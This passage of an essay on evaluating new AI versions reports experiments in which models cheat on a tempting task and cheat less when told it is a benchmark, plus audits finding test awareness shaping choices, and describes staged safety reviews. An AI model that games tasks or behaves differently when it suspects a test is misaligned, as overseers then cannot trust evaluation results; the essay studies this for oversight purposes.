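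A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one task.

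If these results hold up, they show that comparisons between versions can mislead. With the extra line, the new version cheated about an eighth as often as the old one, but without it, about three-fifths as often. An assessor who used only the recognisable test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Anthropic has looked for this effect inside its models, and its audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the test results for the effect.

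Parallel running largely avoids the problem. The new version receives the same requests as the old one at the same time, so nothing in a request shows that the new version's answer will have no effect.

### A review before each wider use

OpenAI now combines several of these methods. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers the model and the safeguards around it, and OpenAI may hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

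OpenAI tests a model, partly on recorded Codex sessions, before staff can use it for ordinary work. Internal use then works like the first stage of a release. OpenAI monitors everything the model does and uses what it learns to help decide whether to release the model. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

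Use by OpenAI's staff gives a new version some real service before the public depends on it. But staff probably write far more code than the average customer and ask for less medical advice, and their use provides no evidence about requests that only customers make. The staff stage is also risky, because the model can reach the internet and the company's source code.

Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, meaning a lasting tendency to act against its developers' intentions, is very unlikely in the models it covers. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Using the record of earlier models in this way is reasonable because the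 conclusion does not rest on it alone. The report also lists two limitations that would weaken the evidence from that record: a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Such reviews end in a decision rather than a failure probability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's aspiration to turn its safety documents into full safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. The company acknowledges how hard it will be to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.
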